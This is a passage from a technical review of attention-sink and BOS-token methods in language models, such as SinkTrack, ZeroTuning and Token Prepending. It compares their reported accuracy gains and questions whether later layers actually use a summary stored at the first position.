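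The reported gains depend heavily on the method used for comparison, as these accuracies in percent show.

| Model and test | Direct answer | Chain of thought | SinkTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, M3CoT | 39.20 | 44.11 | 66.94 |
| Gemma 3 12B, M3CoT | 41.90 | 60.32 | 60.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SQuAD2.0 (reading) | 78.69 | 58.19 | 79.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, QuAC | 52.45 | 46.95 | 53.51 |

The 21.6-point gain on SQuAD2.0 that Liu and colleagues highlight is relative to chain of thought, which did badly on that test. The gain over direct answers is 1.1 points. The 22.8-point gain on M3CoT disappeared when Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own prompts. Chain of thought alone scored 62.99 percent and SinkTrack scored 62.68 percent, so much of the original gain may reflect a weak baseline.

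SinkTrack left the attention to BOS almost unchanged. In one test with Llama 3.1 8B and a prompt of about 8,000 tokens, the first generated token put 56 percent of its attention on BOS, and the 1,024th put 58 percent. SinkTrack is therefore a cleaner test of v0's contribution than BOS Summary in Qwen3-VL, where a and v0 both changed. Its modest gains over the better baseline are weak evidence that the content of v0 helps.

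Yoo and colleagues tried a related change in Qwen2.5-Omni, letting the sink attend to features from the video and audio encoders. Accuracy on AVHBench was 70.91 percent, compared with 71.25 percent when the sink attended to the language model's own vectors.

A single vector can also hold only a limited amount of information. On QuAC with Llama, SinkTrack beat direct answers by 5.3 points on the 1,000 questions in the shortest conversations, but by 1.1 points on all 7,354. Liu and colleagues suggest that this decline may be an early sign of the vector's limited capacity.

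### Rescaling attention without a summary

ZeroTuning changes how much attention the first token receives and leaves its content alone. Han and colleagues multiply the weight on the first token by a factor γ and rescale all the weights so that they sum to one again. In the notation of the equation, the new weight and output are

a′ = γa / (1 + (γ − 1)a)

o′ = a′·v0 + (1 − a′)·m

The average m of the other value vectors does not change, because the other weights stay in the same proportion to each other. If a = 0.8 and γ = 0.5, then a′ is 0.67, and the share of m in the output rises from 0.20 to 0.33. With γ = 1.5, that share falls to 0.14.

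The best setting depends on the task. Llama 3.1 8B judged film reviews better with more attention on the first token, but did better on two question-answering tests with less. The best setting also differed between heads, so the full method uses labelled examples to choose both the heads and γ. It raised the model's average accuracy by 11.7 points, to 71.4 percent, on seven classification tasks, and by 2.6 points, to 61.5 percent, on seven multiple-choice tests. On one of the classification tasks, ZeroTuning scored 82.4 percent, compared with 81.2 percent for a small fine-tuning run that used the same 500 labelled examples.

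BOS still attends only to itself under ZeroTuning, so v0 contains nothing about the prompt in any layer. The gains must come from changing a. A rise in accuracy after a change to BOS therefore doesn't by itself show that later layers are using a summary.

Zhu and colleagues' comparison does not establish how much the summary adds. Averaged over four image benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL scored 73.98 percent with ZeroTuning and 74.27 percent with BOS Summary. They also used a simpler version of ZeroTuning, with one factor for all heads. With it, Qwen3-VL scored almost seven points below plain chain of thought on M3CoT, even though the options included γ = 1, which changes nothing. BOS Summary's lead over ZeroTuning there is therefore weak evidence for the value of a summary.

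In *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference*, Pei, Huang and colleagues (2025) let all image tokens in LLaVA-7B attend to later text. This raised accuracy on TextVQA, a test of reading text in images, from 32.0 to 38.5 percent, so access to later tokens can help without any special role for BOS. Another version, which needs less computation, adds the scores of later tokens to the first position's score. They report that it sometimes works better than letting image tokens attend to later text, although it passes on no content from the later tokens and only changes *a*.

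### Whether later layers use the content

Giving BOS the summary of a different prompt could separate the two effects. Attention to BOS would probably change similarly, but the content would be wrong. If accuracy still rose, the summary's content could not be the reason.

An experiment on sentence embeddings comes close to such a control. *Token Prepending* (Fu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) asked Llama 2 7B to express a sentence in one word and used the last token's vector as the embedding. It added an empty slot to the prompt and, between early layers, copied the last token's vector into that slot. Tokens after the slot could then attend to a summary of the whole sentence, with the causal mask unchanged. The table shows the average rank correlation, times 100, between embedding similarity and human ratings.

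| Position of the slot | Score |
|---|---|
| No slot | 70.03 |
| Just before the sentence | 77.19 |
| At the very start of the prompt | 76.35 |
| After the sentence | 75.54 |

Placing the slot after the sentence prevented the sentence's tokens from attending to the summary, but most of the gain remained. Only the last 1.65 points can come from letting those tokens attend to it. The rest must come from elsewhere, such as the few prompt tokens that follow the slot.

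Training can teach a model to use a summary token. *Causal2Vec* runs the text through a small bidirectional encoder, averages the resulting vectors and places the average just before the text in a causal model. It then trains the causal model to produce embeddings. With Llama 2 7B, the average score over 56 datasets was 64.94, compared with 64.14 for LLM2Vec, which makes the model's own attention bidirectional. However, the added encoder was already an embedding model, and the final embedding includes the summary token's output, so some of the embedding's quality may come from the encoder without the other tokens using the summary.

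Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *All You Need is One* that a single averaged token can help even a model that hasn't been trained to use it. They placed the average of the input's vectors in front of the learned prompt tokens in T5, and accuracy rose on two tests. With ten such tokens, accuracy was lower than with none. T5's encoder is bidirectional, so its tokens could exchange this information without the extra one.

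The experiments make it likely that later layers can use a summary at or near the first position, especially after training. They are not evidence that unmodified causal models keep a summary there, because every method had to lift the mask or add a vector that the mask would otherwise exclude. The collapse in SinkTrack's first design suggests that heads rely on something else at BOS, although a summary in an unfamiliar form could cause the same failure.
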